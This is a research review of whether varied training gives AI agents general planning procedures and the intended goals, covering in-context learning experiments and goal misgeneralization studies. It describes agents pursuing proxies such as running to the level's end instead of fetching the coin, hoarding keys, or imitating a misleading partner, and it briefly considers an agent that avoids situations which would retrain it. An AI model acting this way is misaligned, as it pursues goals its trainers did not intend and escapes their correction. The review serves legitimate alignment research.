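A model probably can't store separate rules for every context, because the number of possible contexts grows very fast with the number of features that vary. Suppose societies differ in 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether people bow and whether they take off their shoes indoors. There are then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible societies, and a visitor who needed a separate set of norms for each would have to learn more than a million sets.

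Often the learner can manage with fixed rules and no heuristic generator. If each feature affects behaviour independently of the rest, 20 rules are enough, including "where people take off their shoes, take off yours". Fixed rules are also enough if the features jointly determine one quantity, such as how formally to speak, and their effects add up. The learner then needs a starting value and the contribution of each of the 20 features, and 21 suitably different societies provide enough information to determine them all. After that, it can behave correctly in more than a million societies it has never visited, without deriving new rules. A tester who froze it and sent it to one of those societies might easily mistake its fixed rules for a heuristic generator.

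This doesn't change much if some features interact. If every pair of features also has its own effect, the learner needs another 190 rules, and if every group of three does too, another 1,140. That makes 1,350 rules, which is still a tiny fraction of the number of societies.

At the other extreme, the right behaviour in each society might bear no relation to its features. The learner would then have to store a separate answer for each society. If each answer is a single yes or no, a million answers take up about 131 kilobytes, which is very little for a network with billions of weights. With 40 features there would be about 1.1 trillion societies, and the answers would take up 137 gigabytes. The network might well run out of memory at that point, but a generator wouldn't help, because nothing about a society would indicate how to behave there. A newcomer couldn't derive the answer and would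 have to learn it by trial and error.

The memory argument works for contexts between these extremes, where no short list of separate rules covers them but one computation does. In a maze, for example, the correct turn at a junction depends on the whole layout, and moving one wall can reverse it, so rules about individual walls can't determine the route. A short search procedure can find the way through any maze. But training on mazes may still produce a single shallow heuristic, because an agent can get out of any maze whose walls all connect by keeping one hand on the wall. Search would have an advantage only if the trainer rewarded short routes or included mazes with detached walls.

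Whether training will favour a general procedure depends less on the number of contexts than on how many separate rules they require and whether one procedure could replace those rules.

Gradient descent can respond to a failure by patching in a rule for that context or by improving the generator, and running out of memory also doesn't determine which it does. Suppose a training batch contains failures from 100 societies. A patch for one society reduces the loss only there, so averaging over the batch shrinks its gradient to about a hundredth, while a change that helps in all 100 keeps its full gradient. This favours improving the generator, provided that a crude version already influences what the agent does. Until then, gradient descent can only reduce the loss by adding patches. Experiments are needed to show whether the outcome then depends on memory limits or on how quickly a network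 learns each solution.

Failures on rare cases don't always produce a better general rule. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to classify celebrities' hair as blond or dark, using about 162,000 photographs, of which 1,387 (0.85%) showed blond men. The network classified 94.6% of test photographs correctly overall, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men, the group on which it did worst. The examples of blond men in training had not stopped it from relying on gender. It may have memorised them as exceptions, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% without any new photographs.

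### Would training find the generator?

Ruthenis's critic thought the original argument was a tautology. Whenever training on R produces an agent that pursues something else, Ruthenis can say that the environments weren't diverse enough or that training stopped too soon, so no result could count against him. Ruthenis at first accepted the description. He replied that every added scenario carries information about what R is and isn't, and that training with complete diversity and zero loss would identify R uniquely. The critic saw no reason to treat that as the ideal that real training approximates, since anyone can define "selecting hard enough" so that it guarantees the result they expect.

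The memory argument is stronger because it relies on a cause that an experimenter could vary. The critic accepted part of it, agreeing that a competent agent would need some way to adapt to new situations. But Ruthenis also defines a sufficiently diverse environment as one in which training must produce a generator, which makes the argument circular again. We can use it to make predictions only if we can measure diversity before we know what training produced, for example by counting how many separate rules the contexts require.

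Another commenter asked why heuristics that score well in every training context would be any less stable than an agent that pursues R. If they win every chess game and cross every room, the commenter argued, the gradient is zero and nothing changes them. Ruthenis replied that heuristics that always point the agent towards R amount to an R-pursuer, and that any others will score worse somewhere, so training will replace them as long as a series of small improvements leads to something better.

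His answer is weak for a fixed mixture of contexts, because two agents can score perfectly throughout training and behave quite differently afterwards, and training can't correct a difference that never affects the score. It is stronger for a stream of new contexts, because heuristics that worked in the first thousand may fail in the next one. They remain stable only if they also cover every later context, as the 20 rules about societies do.

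An agent can also be stable because it avoids whatever would change it. One commenter imagined a reward function that gives high reward for taking drugs. A system that always refuses drugs never receives that reward, so training never pushes it towards taking them. Ruling this out would require a guarantee that the agent repeatedly tries every rewarding course of action, which is a far stronger condition than diverse training. Ruthenis agreed that practical training offers no such guarantee, but maintained that agents would still come closer to the ideal as their training did.

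The most serious gap in the argument, which Turner complained of in *Value Formation*, is that a design may score well without training ever leading to it. *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* makes this point about wrapper-minds, arguing that an agent that already has a fixed goal will want to protect it, but that this doesn't explain how it came to have one. In *kh's Shortform*, a thread of notes on learning theory, the forum user kh writes that gradient descent and other local methods do not find global optima, and is about 95% confident in claims of this kind. A commenter under Ruthenis's post added that developers don't come close to zero loss anyway, since reaching it on GPT-3's training data would take an enormous amount of computation.

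Ruthenis's reply holds only if a series of small improvements leads to the better design, and he doesn't show that one does. His critic offers a more detailed route to a generator. A learner that explores will notice that certain ways of thinking tend to have certain results, and it can form heuristics about its own heuristics, each of which helps a little as soon as it appears. The critic expects this to produce a general tool that can take on almost any goal. Human planning looks like such a tool. A mutation that tied all of a person's plans to spreading their genes might have done well under natural selection, but probably no small change would have produced it. Both sides expect capable agents to have a generator, but they disagree about what it would serve.

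Constant novelty might also prevent the agent from learning anything stable. The critic thought it more likely than not that heavy randomisation would make the agent's behaviour swing back and forth, with each batch of contexts undoing what the last had taught. Ruthenis never answered this directly, but he later said that the trainer's rewards need to be coherent, so that every odd version of the game rewards winning the race, for instance. This partly answers the objection, because rules for particular contexts would keep overwriting each other, while every batch would reinforce anything useful in all contexts. But if the contexts differ so much that no early, crude procedure helps in most of them, no learning would accumulate and the agent's behaviour would keep swinging as the critic expected.

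One commenter doubted that agents which work out their behaviour by explicit optimisation could compete in rich environments, because searching for an answer takes more computation than looking up a stored one. Training can usually use much more computation than the agent it produces, so it makes sense to find answers during training and store them. Ruthenis replied that an agent can plan in large steps and leave the details to habit, as somebody who decides to make coffee doesn't plan each finger movement. This can greatly reduce the number of plans to compare. For example, an agent that considers every sequence of six movements, with ten options for each, has a million plans to compare, but only 125 if it instead plans three steps ahead and chooses from five learned routines at each step.

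The agent can also reuse what it derives. If working out a rule takes 1,000 evaluations and the agent then applies the rule 1,000 times, the derivation adds one evaluation per use, compared with 100 if the agent leaves the context after ten uses. A generator is therefore most worthwhile when the agent makes many decisions in each new context.

### What would control the generator?

Ruthenis originally said that the generator must rank above the heuristics so that it can suppress or edit them when they stop serving R. His critic asked why the heuristics couldn't just call the generator when they need it, store the new rules it returns, and carry on as before. A rule such as "in a strange place, think about how to get back to a familiar one" would be enough to trigger it. The critic quoted nostalgebraist's view that human capabilities resemble general tools which "can be 'plugged in' to many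 different (sub)goals". An agent that has decided to build a fast boat to win a race needs help building the boat, and keeping the race in mind at every step might only distract it.

Ruthenis objected that an agent without a goal that holds across contexts would have nothing to ask the generator for in an unfamiliar place. The critic replied that something in the unfamiliar place will resemble something the agent knows, and that this will suggest a first goal, perhaps just finding out which actions are available. An agent whose fixed goal is to win has the same difficulty, since it doesn't yet know what counts as winning there.

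Ruthenis and a critic disagree about how an agent trained on thousands of games would win one it has never seen. Ruthenis thinks it would explore, build a model of the game, and pass the model to a component that sets a goal. If that component keeps choosing goals that lead to winning, even in games unlike those in training, he infers that it must contain some idea of winning that applies to all games. The critic thinks ordinary shards would be enough. An agent that sees armed players in red and blue will recall similar games and try shooting at the other colour. If the winning move is to stand still for 30 seconds, neither kind of agent could predict that, so either would have to try different actions and see what scores.

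The critic's reply raises another possibility, which neither of them treats as a separate design. Varied training might teach an agent to seek reward without giving it any particular goal. In a new context, the agent would find out what brings reward and pursue that. Goals carried over from training would get in its way only if what the trainers score changes from one context to the next.

Scores in familiar contexts can't distinguish these designs. The critic raises this objection to every argument that infers structure from behaviour, and thinks such arguments need additional evidence about which structures networks tend to learn. Behaviour in new contexts can be better evidence, if the test is well chosen. The critic's example is an animal that discovers it can clone itself. An animal that wants to spread its genes should then change its behaviour, while one that wants food, safety and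 mates will carry on as before, even though those wants exist because they helped to spread its genes.

The same kind of test applies to artificial agents. The table lists four things that varied training might build and what we would expect to observe from each, though real agents may combine them. We still need evidence from inside the model to tell a compiled objective from one that gradient descent encoded in the weights.

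| What training built | Behaviour in a new context | Test that would help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| A library of rules with context detection | The agent applies the rules of the familiar context that the new one most resembles. It does well if the new context only recombines known features. | Change how the features interact. The score drops, and more time in the context does not raise it. |
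| Heuristics that call a generator | Familiar cues trigger a local goal, and the agent derives new rules for reaching it. The goal can differ from one context to the next. | Offer a new means to the purpose that its local goals have in common. The agent ignores it unless it also serves a local goal. |
| A compiled objective | The agent derives rules for the same goal everywhere and drops old heuristics that no longer serve it. | Offer the same new means, and the agent adopts it. Stop giving rewards, and it still pursues the same goal. |
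| Inference at runtime of whatever is being scored | The agent explores, finds out what earns reward, and pursues that. | Change what earns reward partway through, and its goal changes too. Withhold all feedback, and it has no goal to pursue. |

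## When does task variety turn memorising into general learning?

On familiar tasks, a model that has stored rules can score as well as one that derives them. Several research groups have used small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to measure where models switch from storing rules to deriving them. They study in-context learning, in which a model learns a task at runtime from examples in its input. For instance, a language model can read a few translated sentences and then translate a new one in the same way.

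### The regression experiment

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose a problem whose best possible answer they could calculate. Each task is a list of D hidden numbers, w. Each input x is also a list of D numbers, and its answer is y = w·x + ε, where w·x is the sum of the products of matching numbers in w and x, and ε is random noise with variance σ². The transformer reads up to 16 pairs of x and y from one task and predicts each y before seeing it. In the main experiments, D was 8 and σ² was 0.25.

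Before training, the team drew M tasks from a normal distribution and kept them fixed. Each training sequence used one of these tasks with fresh inputs and noise, and the team trained the network to reduce the squared error of its predictions. They then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

They compared the network with two reference predictors. One is a lookup that knows the M training tasks and nothing else. It averages them, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples so far:

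ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−Eₗ/2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error that task wᵢ would have made on those examples. No predictor can do better on the training tasks. The other reference is ridge regression, which stores no tasks and computes its estimate from the examples alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X contains the inputs seen so far, one per row, y contains their answers, and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term keeps the estimate close to zero while there is little evidence. No predictor can do better on new tasks from the full distribution.

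For example, suppose w is a single number, the lookup stores only the tasks w = 1 and w = 3, and the true task is w = 2. The noise variance is 0.25, and the first example has an input of 1 and an answer of 2.1. The lookup gives w = 3 a weight of 0.69 and estimates w at 2.4, while ridge regression estimates 2.1/1.25 = 1.7. After ten identical examples, ridge regression estimates 21/10.25 = 2.05. The lookup now puts almost all its weight on w = 3, because 2.1 is slightly closer to 3 than to 1, so its estimate has moved further from the true value, to about 3.

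With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the lookup, doing as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. To locate a threshold, Raventós and colleagues trained the network on more sequences from the same tasks. Below the threshold, this extra training made the network more like the lookup, and above it, more like ridge regression. For their 8-layer base model, the threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. For a small model with 4 layers and half the width, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096.

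All M tasks were present from the start, so the mixture of contexts was fixed. The base model trained on 500,000 batches of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences, so with 2¹⁵ tasks, each task came up about 3,900 times. Ruthenis's hypothesis relies on a stream of new contexts, but here a general procedure appeared without one.

The general solution also appeared even though its training loss was slightly higher than the lookup's, which is the lowest possible. Someone reasoning only from training loss would have predicted the lookup at every value of M. This is an example of the problem Turner complained of in Ruthenis's post, but here training produced a more general solution than the loss alone would suggest.

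Perhaps the network couldn't store so many tasks precisely, and its memory of them blurred into something like the full distribution. The team tested this by giving the lookup a version of each task blurred by an amount chosen to suit new tasks, and the transformer still did better. A simple count doesn't suggest a shortage of memory either, since storing 2¹⁵ tasks takes 262,144 numbers and a transformer of the base model's shape has about 1.6 million weights. But a network also needs weights to find the right task, and making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold, as expected if memory were the limit. Widening the base model made no difference.

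### How the threshold depends on dimension

In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) derived a threshold mathematically for a much simpler model. Their model is a single attention layer, the component a transformer uses to compare different parts of its input, with the nonlinear steps removed. It has about D² weights to learn.

Their measure of generality is g, the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. A model that relies on stored tasks has a large g, while for ridge regression g is zero. In the limit of large D, long inputs and plentiful training data, they found

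g = (1 − κ)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if κ < 1, and g = 0 if κ > 1

where κ = M/D, ρ is the noise variance, and c is a constant that relates the amount of training data to the length of the inputs. The gap closes when the number of tasks reaches the number of dimensions. This makes geometric sense, because fewer than D task vectors leave some directions unused, and a model can ignore those directions in training at no cost. With shorter inputs, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/κ when κ is large. The lookup would need a number of tasks exponential in D to achieve the same. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, though simulations agree with the results.

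The theory predicts the threshold's scaling more accurately than its size. When Raventós and colleagues raised D from 8 to 16 and then 32, their threshold rose from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks. It stayed proportional to D, as the theory predicts, but at about 2,000 tasks per dimension rather than the predicted one. The two groups defined their thresholds differently, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that a full transformer can implement something close to the lookup and a single linear layer can't, so the general procedure has a stronger competitor in the transformer.

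### Memory or learning speed?

According to Ruthenis's memory argument, training builds a general procedure because the agent can't store a rule for every situation. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) tested that explanation on a small classification task. They made a list of items, each a random vector of 63 numbers with a random label of +1 or −1. The network read 100 labelled items from the list and then had to label one of them again. It could either recall the label from its weights or find the item in the input and copy its label. Only copying works for items it never saw in training. The network memorised labels when the list had far fewer than about 10,000 items, and learned to copy when it had far more.

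Nguyen and Reddy modelled the network as a memorising circuit and a copying circuit whose outputs add up. At first, the copying circuit learns at a rate proportional to c/n, where n is the number of examples in the input and c is the average probability that the memorising circuit still gives to the wrong label. As memorising succeeds, c falls towards zero and copying stops improving, which is gradient starvation again. The network learns to copy only if

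t_copy < 2∫c dt

where t_copy is the time copying would need if nothing were memorised, and the integral runs over the whole of training. The right-hand side measures how long memorising takes.

According to the theory, t_copy grows in proportion to n. In experiments with the memorising circuit alone, Nguyen and Reddy found that memorising time grows roughly as M to the power 0.7. The threshold should therefore grow as n to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. In the full network, they measured an exponent of 1.41.

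The network could memorise every list Nguyen and Reddy tried, from 500 to 50,000 items, in a finite time, so it had room for all the labels. It still learned to copy when the list was long, because copying was quicker to learn. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. In about 250 runs with 9,666 items, copying usually appeared early or not at all. Nguyen and Reddy don't rule out that memory limits matter in other networks.

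Ruthenis assumed, without showing it, that small improvements can lead to a general procedure. Another of Nguyen and Reddy's experiments bears on this. The 100 labels in an input are rarely split evenly, and the target is slightly more likely to have the more common label. This weak clue strengthens the copying circuit before it can match items properly. When Nguyen and Reddy forced every input to contain 50 labels of each kind, the threshold rose sharply and many runs never learned to copy. In the ordinary data, a series of small improvements did lead to the general solution, but this depended on an incidental feature of how they generated the inputs.

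Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence that one threshold depends on speed and another on memory. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from M Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the present one. Each chain had ten states and its own transition probabilities. The network could identify the chain and recall its stored probabilities, or estimate from the sequence which states tend to follow the present one.

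By disabling connections one at a time, they traced a separate circuit for each solution. The general solution uses an induction head. Its first layer tags each position with the state before it, and its second layer finds the positions whose tag matches the present state and averages the states there. The memorising circuit, which they call a task recognition head, computes

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), then π = ψ(sₙ, φ)

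The function λ encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and the average of these codes is a task vector φ that identifies the chain. The function ψ then turns φ and the current state sₙ into probabilities π for the next state. When the team inserted the task vector from a chain B sequence while the network was processing chain A, the network predicted as if it were processing chain B.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them and never formed an induction head. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled this threshold. Giving the network each chain's identity, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold. Slowing the induction head's learning did not change the network's size or structure, so the threshold depends on how fast the network memorises relative to how fast it learns the induction head, as in Nguyen and Reddy's work.

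Gibson and colleagues expect the network never to memorise above a higher threshold, which they put at about 7,000 chains by extrapolation and about 5,000 by another method. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from ψ cut the corresponding limit by a factor of ten, which suggests that the limit comes from the network's capacity to store and retrieve chains. Limited memory could therefore explain the higher threshold, but it is not a plausible explanation for the lower one.

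The stripped-down circuit could also generalise without any induction head. Its predictions for new chains approached the best possible when it trained on enough chains and its task vector had room for about 100 numbers, enough for every probability in the ten-by-ten transition matrix. A good score on new chains is therefore not enough to identify the circuit that produced it.

### Why a general solution can fade

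Gibson and colleagues found that when the number of chains, M, was between their two thresholds, the induction head formed first and the memorising circuit later took over, a pattern researchers call transience. The general solution lasted longer as M approached the upper threshold, M₂, with its duration growing roughly as 1/(M₂ − M)². If M₂ is 7,000, increasing M from 3,500 to 5,250 would make the general solution last about four times as long.

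The same effect appeared in the regression experiment. In small models with up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the predictions approached ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it towards the lookup. The training time before this turn grew as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it.

Nguyen and Reddy's model suggests how this can happen. Once the network can copy, little loss remains, so memorising continues extremely slowly. Many training schemes also penalise large weights, which steadily weakens the copying circuit unless training to reduce the remaining loss strengthens it again. As memorising removes that loss, the circuit fades. In their simplified model, it did not fade when they left out the penalty.

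Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, described transience and the task thresholds with a single formula. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task like Nguyen and Reddy's, and on estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. In all three settings, they could approximate the network's predictions by a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor. The memorising predictor's weight was 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

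η = γt^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC

Here t is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, and ΔC is its extra complexity. They calculated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and stored data and raising the compressed size to a power β. They chose α, β and γ to fit the network's predictions.

Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the network generalises. The loss term grows as training continues, and because the memorising predictor almost always fits the training data better, it eventually wins. Setting η to zero gives the time of the changeover:

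t* = (ΔC/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks increases the data to store and shrinks the advantage in loss, and both effects delay the changeover. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔC/ΔL would quadruple the time until the changeover.

Across many network widths, input lengths and task dimensions, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the network's regression predictions, and it did about as well in the other two settings. Wider networks had a smaller fitted complexity penalty and memorised more. The formula describes behaviour but doesn't identify the circuits behind it, and a rough complexity measure such as compressed file size may not reflect what is hard for a transformer to implement.

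The formula also led Wurgaft and colleagues to dispute a finding of the regression experiment. Raventós and colleagues had reported that above the threshold, further training only brings the network closer to ridge regression, and the threshold didn't move when they trained small models for four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many urns, their networks kept drifting slowly towards memorising. On their account, a network above the threshold may not have trained long enough to memorise, although it might never do so if the two predictors gave almost the same answers. Above Gibson and colleagues' upper threshold, by contrast, the general solution would be permanent. It is hard to tell a very slow drift from one that would stop, because every training run ends.

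Unlike a fixed mixture, Ruthenis's stream of new contexts could prevent transience. If no task ever returns, a stored answer never reduces the loss, so the network has no memorising solution to drift towards.

### Test tasks unlike the training tasks

Most of the tests so far used new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. For the learner in Ruthenis's example, this is like visiting an unknown society drawn from the same population as the earlier ones. A society from outside that population would be a harder test.

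*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied both the number and the spread of training tasks. Each task was a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and the training tasks came from a region of adjustable size. With too little variety, the network did well only on its training data. With more, it could also solve new tasks from the training region, but still failed on tasks almost opposite, at an angle of 175 degrees. With enough variety, it solved those too, along with tasks that did not lie on the sphere. The boundaries between these outcomes depended on number and spread together, so counting the training tasks doesn't fully measure their diversity. The middle outcome also shows that success on new tasks from the training region doesn't guarantee success outside it.

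Adding training tasks can even make results worse. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extended the linear-attention theory to cases where training and test tasks vary in different directions. They described the variation with covariance matrices C_train and C_test, and showed that the test error is the sum of two terms. One ignores which directions the test tasks vary in. The other measures misalignment:

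e_misalign = tr(C_test K)/D

The trace, tr, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. K is a matrix computed from the number of training tasks, the input length, the noise and C_train. K is largest in the directions where the training tasks varied least, so test tasks in those directions produce the most error.

A simpler measure, which replaces K with the inverse of C_train, illustrates the idea. Suppose the training tasks have a variance of 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in another. If the test tasks vary in the same way, the measure is (1.8/1.8 + 0.2/0.2)/2 = 1. If the test tasks have a variance of 2, all in the weak direction, it is (2/0.2)/2 = 5. If that variance is all in the strong direction, it is (2/1.8)/2 = 0.56, which is lower, and therefore better, than when the test tasks match the training tasks.

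When test tasks lay in weak directions, adding training tasks could raise the test error. Presumably, a model that learns the training distribution more precisely also learns to discount features that rarely varied in it. The full measure also ranked test distributions by difficulty almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99) for a two-layer transformer with the usual nonlinear steps.

Letey and colleagues also found that training on the test distribution isn't always best. With few training tasks, a model could do better if those tasks varied in fewer directions than the test tasks, because it learned the main directions well instead of all of them poorly. The advantage shrank as the number of tasks grew. When training across unfamiliar contexts, it may therefore matter as much how the contexts differ as how many there are.

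### What these experiments hold fixed

A transformer that behaves like ridge regression computes a new rule, ŵ, for each task, which makes it a heuristic generator. The broadest of the three claims therefore holds in these settings, though the networks are small and the tasks are simple enough to write as formulas.

The experiments don't test whether the generator compiles values, because the objective never changes. In the regression experiment, a good prediction is one close to the true answer in every task, so a network that moves from the lookup to ridge regression changes its method but still has the same objective. The input also contains correct answers to learn from, whereas the newcomer to a society has no list of actions that made people there happy.

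## Does varied training teach agents the intended goal?

A reinforcement learning agent has to infer from its rewards both what goal to pursue and how to achieve it. In 2022, two teams published the first demonstrations of agents that learned a skill from varied training but used it to pursue the wrong goal.

### Coins, cheese and keys

CoinRun is a simple video game. The agent's character starts at the left end of a level, and the agent is rewarded only for reaching the single coin at the right end. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle levels they have never played, so a program generates as many different levels as the experimenter wants.

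Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels and tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward. The agents learned to handle obstacles and enemies because these varied between levels. The coin was always in the same place, so the 100,000 levels amounted to a single context for learning R.

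An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often by accident, so success rates in this test should be compared with a baseline. Langosco and colleagues measured this baseline by making the coin invisible. Their ordinary agents got the coin more often than that, so they may have learned a little about the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, an agent with standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%.

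The results improved greatly when the team placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000), and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level. These agents learned to fetch coins from anywhere in the level.

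Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze experiment. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when they put the cheese elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in the test, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that when the region is small, an agent that heads for the corner and then looks around will reach the cheese only a few steps late.

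The proxy doesn't have to match R perfectly in training. In another maze, the agent collected keys to open chests, but only opening chests earned a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests the agent could open. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying.

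It can even be hard to say which proxy an agent has learned. These agents had two parts, an actor that chose the actions and a critic that predicted future reward and guided the actor's training. In CoinRun, the critic predicted high reward near the wall at the end of the level, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. Langosco and colleagues then let the character pass through the wall. All 114 times the character reached the wall, the actor ran it straight through, even though this meant leaving the place the critic rated highest.

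### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

An agent that does badly in a new environment may just be malfunctioning, so Langosco and colleagues counted a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent got low reward and its behaviour looked goal-directed. They classed the agent's path τ as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over many possible goal-seeking agents, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over "devices", which only react in fixed ways to what they observe.

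They checked this definition on scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, −ln p was 14.1 for agents and 30 for devices, so the agent explanation was far more probable. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the figures were 72 and 69, so the agent explanation had a probability of only about 7%. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't formally specify how low the reward must be.

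Shah and colleagues used a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement. The system must be able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour must be consistent with some other goal. Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally, so neither can identify value compilation. Competence in these tests is only weak evidence of a heuristic generator, because stored rules such as "jump over gaps" work in any CoinRun level.

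### More episodes or longer ones?

Shah and colleagues used a grid with apples, monsters and shields to show the difference between more training and more useful training. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster hits it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy (the rule an agent uses to choose its actions) is to focus on collecting shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

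The team trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on the shortest episodes had little chance to learn that shields lose their value. In the test, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. The agents trained on 100 and 200 steps behaved almost identically. Once the monsters had gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

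All the agents trained for at least 3 billion steps. Each episode had a new arrangement of apples, monsters and shields, so over the same number of steps, agents trained on 25-step episodes saw four times as many arrangements as agents trained on 100-step episodes. The extra variety didn't help, but the longer episodes did, because they included a situation in which pursuing shields and pursuing apples led to different actions.

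The 25-step agent had some evidence about R, since it received points for eating apples and never for picking up a shield. But an agent that overvalued shields still did well in training, so training did little to correct this error. The 25-step agent's behaviour in the test was also intermediate, since it collected more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have.

In another experiment, the agent's own progress created the new situation. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left, and let it learn continuously without resetting the environment. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. No trainer had to design the situation in which chopping faster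 stopped being better, but it arose only after the agent had caused the damage. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent never recovered.

Shah and colleagues studied a real counterpart to the copier who fits into every society by imitating whoever wins praise. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. When the researchers paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed anyway and scored far worse than a random policy, although it could observe its own negative rewards. The procedure it had learned for finding the route in each new episode was imitation. The team that built the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners,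 so that it would learn when to stop following.

These demonstrations prove that goal misgeneralization can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often to expect it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, although they found the example of the imitating agent rather than designing it.

### Which proxy does an agent learn?

If training never separates R from its proxies, the goal the agent learns depends on which features the network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape for this agent.

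In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 trained on one object and then another. Each training maze contained only the goal object, so training did not determine what an agent should do when it saw two. Brown and Young tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

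The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score the objects for each agent. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of Langosco and colleagues' result, so we can't assume that agents generally prefer one or the other.

Agents also kept valuing what they had learned to value in the first stage, even when the second stage no longer rewarded it. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object raises its features' values until the total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4, all values start at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains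 on a red plus sign, the object is already worth 2 because it is red, so training adds only 2 more, raising red to 3 and the plus shape to 1. Without the first stage, the plus shape would have reached 2.

The cross is still worth 2, so in this simplified version the agent would choose a green cross over a green plus about 2.7 times as often as it would choose the plus over the cross (e²⁻¹ ≈ 2.7), even though it trained on the plus most recently. The full model lets features differ in how quickly agents learn them and how easily agents confuse them. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two.

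This complicates the idea that new contexts will correct an agent's proxy. A feature that earned reward in early contexts will weaken the training signal for another feature that appears alongside it later, which is gradient starvation across stages of training. But the order of the stages explained only a small part of the variation in the agents' choices, since a model that ignored order predicted them nearly as well as one that included it. Each agent also came from a single training run, and none went through more than two stages, a very short stream of contexts.

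### Why a few distinguishing situations may not be enough

Two per cent of levels were enough to improve results greatly in CoinRun. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that a small share can also leave the proxy almost unpenalised. A level is one configuration of an environment, and V(π; θ) is the average return on R that policy π earns in level θ, where return is total reward with later rewards counting for less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for R. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on R by more than C.

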